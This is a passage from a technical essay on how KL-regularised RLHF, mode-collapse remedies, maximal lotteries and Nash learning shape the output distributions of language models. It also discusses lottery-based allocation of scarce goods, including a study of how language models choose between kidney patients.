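Then exp(r(y)/β) equals q(y)/π_ref(y), the reference probabilities cancel, and π* is exactly q. This works for any target that gives positive probability to the same outputs as the reference policy. With the right reward on single outputs, RLHF can therefore favour a mixture, whether a fair coin, a five-to-one lottery or any other split. A language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so the main exceptions are targets that give an output zero probability, which would need an infinitely negative reward.

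### How exact must the reward be?

Under π*, the odds between two outputs are their odds under the reference policy multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. If the reference policy answers "Ann" 90% of the time and "Bob" 10%, and β is 0.1, "Bob" needs an extra reward of 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22, for the two to become equally likely. The next table keeps this gap and changes only β.

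| β | Chance of "Ann" | Chance of "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.025 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Halving β turns a fair policy into one that favours Bob as heavily as the reference policy favoured Ann. Changing the reference policy can also tip the balance towards Bob. If a developer fine-tunes it again and it now names Ann only 60% of the time, the old reward gap at β = 0.1 produces a policy that names Bob 86% of the time. The reference odds may also shift when a user writes "Bob or Ann?" instead of "Ann or Bob?", in which case each wording needs its own gap.

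GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, checked this arithmetic in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. One good output had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1 but was less likely under the reference policy. The formula predicts that the preference between them will switch at a β of about 0.13, and in the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

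### Do human comparisons supply that reward?

If annotators think Ann and Bob equally deserving, the two names earn equal rewards, as "heads" and "tails" did. The gap is then 0 rather than the 0.22 needed for an even split, and a reference policy that names Ann 90% of the time leads to a trained policy that does the same. To produce a gap of 0.22, annotators would have to choose Bob about 55% of the time. At β = 1, the gap would have to be 2.2, and they would have to choose him 90% of the time. They would be favouring Bob only to offset the reference policy's tendency to name Ann, which they can't see and which has nothing to do with how deserving either applicant is.

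When people do prefer one answer to another, the trained policy can exaggerate their preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At β = 1 the trained policy gives A and B in the proportion 60:40, because the Bradley–Terry model and the optimal policy then both weight each answer by the exponential of its reward. At β = 0.1 the odds of 1.5 to 1 are raised to the tenth power, and the split is about 98:2. Whether a policy should mirror a 60:40 division of opinion depends on whose view should prevail, but a developer who wanted it to would need both β = 1 and an equal starting probability for each answer.

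Developers often use much smaller values of β. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward output about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. At this β, the small error in the fitted reward for "tails" in the earlier coin example would almost eliminate tails. A gap of 0.0022 would turn even odds into nine to one.

Some developers reverse the two policies in the penalty and use KL(π_ref, π), the *forward* KL, because they expect it to keep more of the reference policy's variety. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the total probability of all strategies except the best-rewarded one is at most β/gap times their total under the reference policy, where the gap is the difference in reward between the best and second-best strategies. For example, if the reference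 policy gives two answers equal probability, the gap is 0.1 and β = 0.001, the worse answer keeps a probability of at most 0.5%.

### Mode collapse and a reward that corrects for it

*Mode collapse* occurs when a policy concentrates its probability on one or a few outputs even though others are as good. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the optimum of the penalised objective is often a collapsed policy, so a developer would get one even by optimising perfectly. One cause is tiny reward differences when β is small. The other is that outputs with equal rewards keep their relative odds from the reference policy at every β. If the reference policy almost never gives one kind of correct answer, weakening the penalty won't make it more common relative to equally rewarded answers. "Designed to mode collapse" is a little strong in this second case, since the objective keeps an imbalance that was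 already there.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), calculates the missing gap. It takes the outputs whose reward reaches some threshold and picks one that is likely under the reference policy, z, as an anchor. Every other good output y then receives

r(z) + β[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

In the example, "Ann" is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while "Bob" receives 1 + 0.1 × log 9 = 1.22. If the developer halves β, the bonus also halves and the optimum stays at 50:50. With a fixed anchor, this is still a sample-level reward because it uses the reference policy's probabilities, not those of the policy being trained.

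To test it, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. Under the ordinary penalty, all but one run ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the model favoured from the start. Equal rewards should have left the odds between 1 and 2 unchanged, so unless those odds were already extreme, the training process itself must have added to the imbalance. With MARA, many runs gave both numbers about equally often and still earned nearly the full reward.

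The gains on less artificial tasks were smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' requests and scored its answers to creative questions with a second reward model that wasn't used in training. The average score was 1.32 under GRPO (a standard training algorithm that compares several outputs for the same prompt), 1.45 under MARA, and 1.60 under MARA with the forward KL. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.96 under GRPO to 4.14 under MARA and 4.62 under MARA with the forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the smaller increase could be noise, and a separate measure of variety in meaning didn't improve. In two searches for drug-like molecules, MARA found about 4% more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method.

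MARA is designed to make each good output equally likely, which can still leave people with unequal chances. If the model has two ways of writing "Give it to Bob" and one of writing "Give it to Ann", Bob's chance is two thirds.

### Is collapse inevitable without the penalty?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the average reward itself. They argue that maximising it leads inevitably to collapse, even among equally good outcomes and with perfect exploration. In their idealised model, training adjusts the policy continuously in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i, and let aᵢ be its *advantage*, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's current average. They prove that

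d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Each advantage counts in proportion to how often the outcome already occurs, so common outcomes get a larger push.

Under the equation, equal advantages favour the more common outcome only when they are above zero. Sinha and colleagues make the claim without that condition. If "Ann" and "Bob" are the only outputs and both earn 1, the average is also 1, so both advantages are zero and the odds never change.

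These advantages are above zero as long as the policy sometimes produces something worse. Suppose it starts with 50% "Ann", 30% "Bob" and 20% unusable answers that earn nothing. Both names have an advantage of 0.2, and Ann pulls ahead at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. Solving the equation shows that the odds of Ann to Bob rise from 1.7 to 1 at the start to about 3.8 to 1 when unusable answers have fallen to 1%, and about 9.5 to 1 when they have fallen to 0.1%. After that, each further tenfold fall in unusable answers roughly triples the odds. This growth is much slower than the exponential growth Sinha and colleagues describe, but it never stops. The odds stay at 1 to 1 if the two names start equally likely.

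In practice, training doesn't keep equally correct outputs equally likely, because it estimates each update from a few sampled outputs. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, simulated GRPO without a KL penalty on a problem with three equally correct outputs. Even when all three began with the same probability, one of them, determined by chance, came to dominate. An output with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples, so training can seldom reinforce it.

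Sinha and colleagues say that their equation holds with or without a KL penalty, provided the objective remains expected reward. But the penalty changes the objective, so the equation then applies to the penalised reward, r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. If Ann and Bob have the same reward and Ann's odds against Bob rise above their value under the reference policy, her penalised reward drops below his. At π* all the penalised rewards are equal, so the drift stops. Unpenalised training therefore tends to collapse among equally good outputs when some outputs are worse and the good ones have unequal probabilities, or when sampling makes those probabilities unequal. In their idealised model, a KL penalty of any strength gives the odds between equally good outputs a fixed point to return to, which is their value under the reference policy.

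### Dividing the reward by frequency

Sinha and colleagues propose *inverse probability scaling*, which divides each outcome's reward by how often that outcome occurs among several outputs sampled for the same prompt. If six of eight outputs name Ann and two name Bob, and both names have a reward of 1, each "Ann" receives 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each "Bob" receives 1/0.25 = 4. Training therefore reinforces the rarer name more strongly until both are equally likely. In general, training settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

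HypoSpace measures what share of the valid answers a model finds on reasoning problems that each have many. Models trained with GRPO found 16% on problems about cause and effect, 32% on reconstructing three-dimensional structures and 10% on problems about gene interactions. With inverse probability scaling, the figures rose to 44%, 90% and 61%. The method also counts outcomes rather than the individual routes to them. On a small grid, 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another, with the same reward for each goal. The model trained with GRPO eventually went almost always to the first goal, while the one trained with scaling kept visiting both.

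Making probability proportional to reward is an odd target for most purposes, though. Suppose two good answers get a reward of 1 each and 98 poor ones get 0.1 each. The poor answers then get 83% of the probability. The target also depends on where the reward scale puts zero, which Bradley–Terry data can't determine. Rewards of 1 and 2 give a split of 1:2, but adding 10 to both makes it 11:12. Neither problem arises when equally deserving claimants get the same reward and everything else gets 0, and the method then aims to give the claimants equal chances. Because it scales the reward using the policy's own frequencies, the scaled reward is not a sample-level reward.

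### Correct answers and limited models

When a program marks answers 1 or 0, all correct answers earn the same reward, so the penalised optimum keeps them in their reference proportions and increases only their total share. If the reference policy is right half the time, the best policy is right 73% of the time at β = 1, 90% at β = 0.45 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy with its wrong answers filtered out. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same proportions and proposes penalising only changes in the mix of correct answers, so that the penalty no longer limits their total share.

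In theory, a developer can remove the errors and keep the variety by weakening the penalty. Dymetman's main point is that this can fail when the model can't represent the filtered policy. In his example, a sequence has three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and is valid if the first and last match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. But his model chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, without access to the first.

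At β = 0.5, the trained policy spread its probability over about 19 sequences. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which a model can produce by copying the previous symbol each time. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. This model can't produce all nine valid sequences in the right proportions, but it can easily repeat one of them, and a small β makes validity matter far more than variety.

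The model could represent other policies much closer to the filtered policy, which Dymetman takes as evidence against the objective. But one of them was valid only 39% of the time, so a developer who mainly wants correct answers might reasonably prefer the collapsed policy. He also found that a model able to represent the filtered policy still collapsed at small β when training started from the reference policy. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse considerably. A large language model can easily give two names 50% each, so limits on what a model can represent are more likely to matter for long answers whose distant parts have to fit together.

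A stronger penalty can preserve variety but reduce the share of problems the model solves. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested values of β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with half a billion parameters, and compared the penalty with a method that stores correct solutions and trains on them again. On a planning task where the initial policy was already varied, β = 0.3 preserved that variety, and the model solved 83% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 80% for the stored-solution method. On a mathematical task, the same β gave more variety than the stored-solution method but cut the share of problems solved from 82% to 21%.

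### Which standard does the penalty meet?

With a KL penalty, a reward on single outputs can meet the second of the three standards for expressing a goal. It can make any one target policy the only optimum, if that policy can produce the same set of outputs as the reference policy. Without the penalty, the reward could do this only for deterministic policies.

Keeping the model close to its starting point meets the third standard, ranking all policies correctly, only in special cases. With the reward set for a target q, the objective equals −β KL(π, q), so it ranks policies by their divergence from q. This is the ranking we want for a fair choice between two names, since a 60–40 policy scores higher than a 90–10 one. But it is the wrong ranking for the library that wants at least half its recommendations to be local. A suitable reward makes the library's best policy, the even mix, optimal,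 but the objective then ranks a policy with 40% local books above one with 90%, even though only the second meets the quota.

Strict concavity also excludes some goals that have more than one best policy. Suppose a developer wants the model to name the same person under "Ann or Bob?" and "Bob or Ann?", and doesn't mind which. "Always Ann" and "always Bob" are then equally good, and a mixture of them is worse. The penalised objective can't produce this ranking, because whenever two policies tie, it gives their mixture a higher score.

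Even where the penalty works, the developer has to set the reward to β log[q(y)/π_ref(y)], which requires the target probabilities q(y), the reference probabilities π_ref(y) and the value of β. Comparisons between pairs of outputs provide none of these. The developer therefore has to choose the distribution first and then calculate each output's reward from it.

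## What should a policy do when people disagree about the best output?

When people disagree about the best output, a developer can look to voting theory for a way to choose the distribution. Suppose residents ask a model what their town should build on an empty site, and it could recommend housing (A), a park (B) or a school (C). Of the residents, 40% rank A over B over C, 35% rank B over C over A, and 25% rank C over A over B.

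Each resident's ranking is consistent, but the majorities go round in a circle:

| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| B against C | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| C against A | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

If one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, voting theorists call the pattern a *Condorcet cycle*. No sample-level reward can reproduce all three majorities. It would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which would make r(A) greater than itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there are no ties and no cycles, some reward agrees with every majority.

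With three outputs, about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings produce a cycle. As the number of outputs grows, a cycle becomes almost certain, at least in a model where annotators draw their rankings at random and no output is too heavily favoured. Real annotators probably agree more than that, and many of the cycles among thousands of outputs may involve different wordings of much the same answer. The theorem doesn't show how often a cycle affects anything people care about.

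### What a fitted reward does with a cycle

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these residents' choices still gives each output a reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), explains that these rewards rank outputs by their *Borda score*, the probability that a random person prefers the output to a randomly drawn alternative. B wins 35% of its comparisons with A and 75% of those with C, for an average of 55%. A averages 52.5% and C 42.5%. So B gets the highest reward, and with a weak enough KL penalty the policy almost always recommends B, the park, although 65% of residents prefer A, housing. The fitted model predicts that about 52% of people prefer B to A, when only 35% do.

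The winner also depends on which outputs the developer compares. Suppose we add a reworded version of B that everyone considers exactly as good as B. B's average falls to 53.3%, because a third of its comparisons are now ties with its own copy. A's average rises to 56.7%, because A beats both versions. The policy now recommends housing, even though nobody has changed their mind. Language models often produce paraphrases, so this is a practical problem. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to outputs with many near neighbours, but someone still has to decide which outputs count as near.

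### The lottery that no output beats

Voting theory has a way to avoid breaking the cycle arbitrarily, which is to choose a lottery. A *maximal lottery* is one that no other lottery beats in expected majority margin. To find it here, let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three outputs. The lottery's expected margin against each output must be at least zero:

- Against A: 20c − 30b ≥ 0, so c is at least 1.5b.
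- Against B: 30a − 50c ≥ 0, so a is at least (5/3)c, and therefore at least 2.5b.
- Against C: 50b − 20a ≥ 0, so a is at most 2.5b.

The last two lines give a = 2.5b, so c must be 1.5b. Since the probabilities add up to 1, b is 0.2. The maximal lottery gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30%.

The mixture's expected margin against A is 0.3 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 0. Against B it is 0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 0, and against C it is 0.2 × 50 − 0.5 × 20 = 0. No output beats it on average, so no mixture of outputs does either. Each probability is proportional to the margin between the other two outputs. A gets the highest probability because B beats C by the largest margin, but that isn't an obvious reason to recommend housing.

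If one output beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it. Voting theorists call that output the *Condorcet winner*.

### Training against a rival

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, turn the same idea into a training method. They replace the reward model with a *preference model*, which reads two outputs and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The score of an output y then depends on a rival policy π′:

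s(y, π′) = Σ π′(y′) P(y preferred to y′)

An output compared with itself counts as one half. In the town example, the scores are as follows.

| Rival policy | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.60 | C |
| Always B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 | A |
| Always C | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.50 | B |
| One third each | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.45 | B |
| Maximal lottery | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Any |

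If the rival never changes, these scores are an ordinary sample-level reward. When that fixed rival gives each output a third of the time, the scores rank the outputs exactly as the Borda scores did, and training leads to "always B". In Nash learning, the rival changes during training. At each step, the software draws one output from the current policy and one from the rival, and uses the predicted preference between them as the reward. Depending on the version, the rival is either a blend of the current policy and the reference policy or a running average of past policies. If the policy drifts towards "always A", the rival also produces A more often, and C starts to win.

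The goal is a policy with the highest possible expected score against its strongest rival. When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by changing its own, which is called a Nash equilibrium. For one prompt and without a KL penalty, the policy is a maximal lottery. As with the pseudo-rewards for Ann and Bob, the scores tie at the best policy, so only a rival that changes with the policy keeps it there. In practice, developers add a KL penalty for both players, which leaves exactly one equilibrium but pulls it towards the reference policy.

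Munos and colleagues argue that this policy also changes more smoothly as the population changes. In their example, three types of people are almost equally common and their preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in numbers switches RLHF from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the equilibrium probabilities barely move. But these probabilities can jump when a cycle ends. If the town's three groups were 49%, 26% and 25%, the maximal lottery would give A 50%, B 2% and C 48%. If 2% of residents then moved from the second group to the first, A would beat both alternatives and its probability would rise to 100%.

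Like ordinary rewards, Nash learning doesn't favor an even split between naming Ann and Bob when everyone is indifferent between them. The margin is then zero, so every lottery over the two names is maximal, including "always Ann". Adding a KL penalty just preserves the reference policy's split, as it does in RLHF.

### The case for maximal lotteries

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses axioms from voting theory to argue that developers should replace standard RLHF with methods that approximate maximal lotteries, and proves that Nash learning is one such method. If a majority ranks one output first, a maximal lottery chooses it. More generally, it chooses any Condorcet winner, an output that a majority prefers to each alternative. Adding exact copies of an output changes only how the copies share its probability. The paper also claims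 that maximal lotteries satisfy a probabilistic form of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that a choice between two options should not depend on a third.

They tested this on copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, by asking for a favourite colour. Each experiment used 2,048 comparisons generated from imaginary voters. In one population, two-fifths of voters ranked red over green over blue, and the rest ranked blue over red over green. Blue was the majority's favourite, but red had the higher Borda score because nobody ranked it last. The RLHF policy answered "red" almost every time, while a policy trained by self-play, a relative of Nash learning, answered "blue". When the researchers removed green from the options, both policies answered "blue". In another population, the rankings of three equal groups formed a cycle. RLHF settled on green, and self-play gave each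 colour about a third of the time.

The experiments confirm the theory for one-word answers and invented voters. But they test independence only where blue beats every other answer, and independence is weaker when majority preferences form a cycle. If C were not an option in the town example, A would beat B and the maximal lottery would never give B. Adding C raises B's probability to 20%, although nobody has changed their view of A and B and the majority still prefers A. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can matter too. If slightly more people preferred a rewording of A to the original, the rewording would take A's entire 50%, which is harmless if both recommend the same thing.

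There is also an argument that a utilitarian could accept. Comparisons don't show how strongly people feel, so a rule that uses only comparisons can choose outputs with low average utility. Halpern and colleagues bound this loss, assuming that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that people's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model in which η measures how reliably they pick what they prefer. For large η, the best possible average utility can be at least about η times what unpenalised RLHF achieves. For a maximal lottery, the ratio is never more than about η/2, and no other rule that uses only anonymous comparisons has a better worst case.

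### Majority or proportion?

Nash learning, which Liu, Long and colleagues describe as a way to preserve minority preferences, does so only when there is no Condorcet winner (an output that a majority prefers to every other). They prove that, if there are no ties, the Nash policy mixes at least three outputs when there is no Condorcet winner and always gives the winner when there is one. With only two outputs, it therefore never gives the one the minority prefers, whether that minority is 40% or 49%.

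A *random ballot* draws one person at random and gives that person's favourite output. If opinion splits 60:40 between two outputs, the policy produces them 60% and 40% of the time. Nobody has a reason to lie about their favourite, because their answer matters only if they are drawn, and then it decides the output.

In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) arrive at a similar rule by adapting Harsanyi's theorem to combine the probabilities with which people, or groups of people, choose each option, instead of their utilities. Their version of the Pareto condition requires any linear statement about choice probabilities that is true of everyone to be true of the planner who chooses for society. For example, if everyone chooses option b at least 10% of the time, the planner must too. They prove that a planner meets this condition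 exactly when its choice probabilities are a weighted average of everyone's, with the same weights for every set of options. They call this *weighted utilitarian* choice.

In their example, 90% of one group and 30% of an equally large group would choose a over b. With equal weights, the planner chooses a 60% of the time. Suppose a is worth 1 to each person who prefers it and −1 to everyone else, and b is worth 0. A planner who maximises total utility always chooses a, which breaks the condition because both groups choose b at least 10% of the time. If the second group's feelings are three times as strong, that planner always chooses b instead. We can't tell from choice data which case we are in, but the weighted average is 60% in both. The weighted average also gives Diamond's two claimants a 50% chance each, as he asked. The maximal lottery rule doesn't determine their chances, because the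 vote is tied.

| Rule | 60:40 split | Town example (A, B, C) | What it treats as fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score, highest wins | Always the majority's output | 0%, 100%, 0% | The output that wins most often against a random alternative |
| Maximal lottery | Always the majority's output | 50%, 20%, 30% | A policy that no alternative beats in expected margin |
| Random ballot | 60:40 | 40%, 35%, 25% | An equal chance for each person to decide |
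| Weighted utilitarian choice, equal weights for all people | 60:40 | 40%, 35%, 25% | Equal influence on the probabilities |

Someone in the 40% can complain, like person 2 in Diamond's example, that they never had a chance. The random ballot gives them one. The majority can reply that people vote to settle a question, and that letting the smaller side win 40% of the time doesn't respect the result.

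A developer who wants a policy's outputs to match the proportions of people's preferences will struggle to achieve this with Nash learning. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that no payoff that is a smooth function only of the share of people who prefer one output to the other can make such a policy the only equilibrium in every case, even when preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. A payoff that also depends on the number of possible outputs can work, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown.

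*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes another approach, which is to infer which divisions of opinion fit the comparisons and train the policy to match them. In the town example, at most 40% of people can have A as their favourite, because only 40% prefer it to C. By the same reasoning, the limits are 35% for B and 25% for C. These limits add up to 100%, so they must be the true shares. Usually the limits add up to more than 100%, and a range of shares is possible.

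### When is mixing the wrong response?

Each user receives one answer, not the distribution. Suppose users, like annotators, are split 60:40 between two answers. A policy that always gives the majority's answer gives 60% of users the one they prefer. A policy that mixes the answers 60:40 does so for only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, because it often gives people the answer the other side prefers. If users can say what they want, the model can do better than either policy by giving each side its own answer. So this is a good objection to mixing for private matters, such as the tone of an email. Personalised answers to political questions are riskier, since they may reinforce what people already think, as Halpern and colleagues warn.

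The objection is weaker when one answer binds everyone. The town can't build something different for each resident, so the dispute is about who gets a say. The objection is also weaker when a group asks repeatedly, because its members can take turns, or when the worry is that millions of users all hear the same opinion.

Some disagreements are about facts. If 60% of annotators think Canberra is the capital of Australia and 40% think it is Sydney, a random ballot gives the wrong answer two times in five. The Pareto condition on choice probabilities has the same fault, since if everyone makes a mistake 10% of the time, the planner must make it too. Majority rule does better. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But majorities can share a misconception, so where a program or a reliable source can check the answer, developers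 should reward correctness and ignore the vote. When the evidence is uncertain, the model should state the uncertainty in each answer. For example, if nobody is sure whether a mushroom is safe, the model should tell every user that, rather than telling 60% of them that it is safe and 40% that it is poisonous.

A single output can also describe several views. In the town example, a fourth output, D, could set out the cases for housing, a park and a school. If every resident ranks D just below their favourite, D beats A by 60% to 40%, B by 65% to 35%, and C by 75% to 25%. D is then a Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always picks it. An ordinary reward can do the same, because D also has the highest Borda score. A random ballot would never pick D, because it is nobody's favourite.

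This works only if people value the overview and the output can include more than one view. Residents who wanted a recommendation might rank D last, and the result would then depend on the original cycle. If the council asks the model to make the decision, D doesn't answer the question, and the choice is again between A, B and C.

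## Should AI systems allocate scarce goods by lottery, and do current models do so?

All the residents of a town can use whatever it builds, even if they wanted something else, but a kidney or a job goes to one person and the others get nothing. Employers, hospitals and welfare offices often use machine learning to score the people who want such a good and give it to whoever scores highest. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that these institutions should often hold a lottery instead. Some public schools and medical schools have already admitted students by lottery, and hospitals have used lotteries to allocate COVID-19 treatments.

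### Claims that outlast the decision

Jain and colleagues build on John Broome's 1990 theory of fairness, in which a person has a *claim* to a good when others owe it to her as a matter of fairness. Need, desert and merit can all create claims. An official who only adds up benefits gives the kidney to the patient who would gain most, and thinks nothing more is owed to the other patient. On Broome's view, the other patient still has a claim, which the official has overridden. The official can't satisfy both claims, but if they are equal, a lottery gives each patient a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction". Person 2 in Diamond's example has a claim of this kind.

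Broome extends the argument to unequal claims. If equal claims deserve equal chances, he finds it implausible that a slightly weaker claim should get no chance. Jain and colleagues turn this into two conditions: stronger claims must have better chances, and every claim must have some chance. Giving the good to the highest scorers violates both, because everyone else has zero chance, however close they came to qualifying. An equal lottery violates only the first. A *weighted lottery*, in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim, meets both.

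Broome's two conditions don't require proportional weights, however. With claims of 3 and 1, a proportional lottery gives the stronger claimant a 3/4 chance, while the welfare function W gives 5/6. Both are compatible with the conditions, so someone still has to decide how fast chances should rise with claims.

### What a weighted lottery costs

One objection to a lottery is that it sometimes gives the good to someone who will benefit less. Suppose two patients will die without a kidney transplant and only one kidney is available. With it, one patient has a 51% chance of surviving and the other 49%. Always choosing the first patient saves 0.51 lives on average. A lottery weighted by these chances saves 0.51² + 0.49² = 0.5002, so about one more patient dies in every hundred such decisions.

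Jain and colleagues contrast this pair with two patients whose chances are 99% and 1%. For these patients, they accept the philosopher Brad Hooker's objection that it would be very unfair if the person with the far weaker claim won the lottery. In Hooker's example, one person would die without a medicine and the other would lose a finger. But the average loss is the same in both cases.

| Survival chances | Lives saved by always choosing the likelier survivor | Lives saved by a weighted lottery | Cost per 100 decisions |
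|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 0.51 | 0.5002 | About 1 life |
| 75% and 25% | 0.75 | 0.625 | 12.5 lives |
| 99% and 1% | 0.99 | 0.9802 | About 1 life |

Lost benefit therefore can't explain why a lottery seems acceptable at 51–49 and outrageous at 99–1. At 51–49, the weaker claimant often wins, but little is lost each time. At 99–1, the weaker claimant wins once in a hundred draws, and that draw almost certainly wastes the kidney. Hooker objects to that one result, so the objection is ex post. Someone who cares about average benefit should worry more about the middle row.

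To answer Hooker's objection, Jain and colleagues propose a *partial lottery*, in which only applicants with claims of middling strength draw lots. If 40 people apply for 10 places, for example, the five strongest applicants might get places outright, the next ten draw lots for the remaining five, and the other 25 get nothing. In simulations where a quarter of applicants succeeded and most claims were near the average, the partial lottery reduced the expected benefit by about 2%.

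Broome's argument still applies at the edges of the draw. Applicant 15 has roughly a one-half chance and applicant 16 has none, although their claims may be nearly equal. The partial lottery improves on a strict cutoff by replacing one drop from certainty to nothing with two drops about half as large, but anyone who accepts Broome's argument will want the chances to fall more gradually.

### When every employer rejects the same person

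A rejection matters more when every other decider rejects the same person. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies used the same vendor, HireVue, for automated hiring tools. If five employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants and all use the same ranking, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If each employer instead holds its own equal lottery, about 24% (0.75⁵) get none, with the same number of interviews. In the simulations, the partial lottery with the 2% loss of benefit cut the share of people rejected by every decider by more than 20%, provided there were more than two deciders.

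This works only if the draws are independent. If the vendor draws once and sends all five employers the same list, every applicant still has a 25% chance with each employer, but 75% again get nothing. Even a reward that used each employer's selection probabilities would score shared and independent draws equally, because they differ only in whether the draws are correlated across employers.

Rejections can also accumulate over time. Someone who gets an early job or treatment often has a stronger claim to the next one, so a small initial advantage can grow into a lasting one. Jain and colleagues find that lotteries reduce this effect if many people start with similar claims and winning helps enough later.

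### Does uncertainty call for a lottery?

Jain and colleagues also argue that choosing the highest scores treats a model's predictions as more certain than they are. They tested this on Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people, treating the risk of staying unemployed for a year or more as a claim to scarce help. Overall, 44% stayed unemployed that long. Among the quarter with the highest predicted risk, only 63.3% did. Replacing that selection with a partial lottery lowered this share by about 0.8%.

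Another of their methods trains eleven models on different samples of the data. People whom every model ranks in the top quarter get help outright. People whom only some models rank there enter a lottery, with chances weighted by the number of models that rank them there. This is close to a random ballot among models. With one type of model, this method allocated 32% of the help by lottery, and the share of recipients who were long-term unemployed fell from 64.3% to 64.1%.

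They suggest that the benefit a lottery gives up may be "illusory", because the predictions were never accurate enough to secure it. That goes too far. If well-calibrated predictions give one person a 60% risk and another 50%, those figures already account for uncertainty, and helping the first person still does more good on average. The Swiss results do show a loss, though a small one. A lottery gives up less benefit when predictions are uncertain, but the reason to hold one must still be fairness or the value of learning. Deciders usually see results only for the people they select, so if they follow a fixed rule, they may never discover its mistakes about everyone else.

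A weighted lottery also reduces the effect of the model's mistakes, but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose two people have equal claims, so each should have a one-half chance, but the model scores one at 0.5 and the other at 0.25. The second person gets nothing if the good goes to the highest scorer, and has a one-third chance under a weighted lottery. If the model underrates a whole group, each member loses part of their chance in the same way.

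Jain and colleagues also don't think that the natural inconsistency of human judges makes deliberate lotteries unnecessary, since human errors often fall hardest on people who already face discrimination. They would not use lotteries in criminal trials. A defendant's guilt doesn't depend on how he compares with other defendants, so there are no competing claims to settle.

### Choosing between two kidney patients

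*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models choose between patients, using scenarios and human answers from earlier studies of how people allocate kidneys. In the main experiment, two patients need the one available kidney, and each is described by age, number of dependent children and daily drinks before diagnosis. The patients differ in one respect in nine of the 14 pairs and in several respects in the other five. The researchers gave each model, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the full series 60 times.

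Among people, 17.31% of answers went against the more common choice for the pair, while models went against their own more common choice in only 0.24% to 6.19% of answers. The human figure comes from single answers by many people, and each model's figure comes from repeated answers by that model, so the comparison doesn't show that any individual person chooses at random. But when doctors disagree, a patient whom most of them would pass over may still meet one who wouldn't. That patient would have almost no chance if every hospital replaced its doctors' judgment with the same model.

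The researchers then repeated the experiment with an option to flip a coin. People used it in scenarios of every kind, but the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less often than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference.

Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on other decisions by the same people. Accuracy for the best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77% without the coin option and from 45% to 66% with it. None of the four had chosen the coin before training, and all did so fairly often afterwards. But more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip the coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

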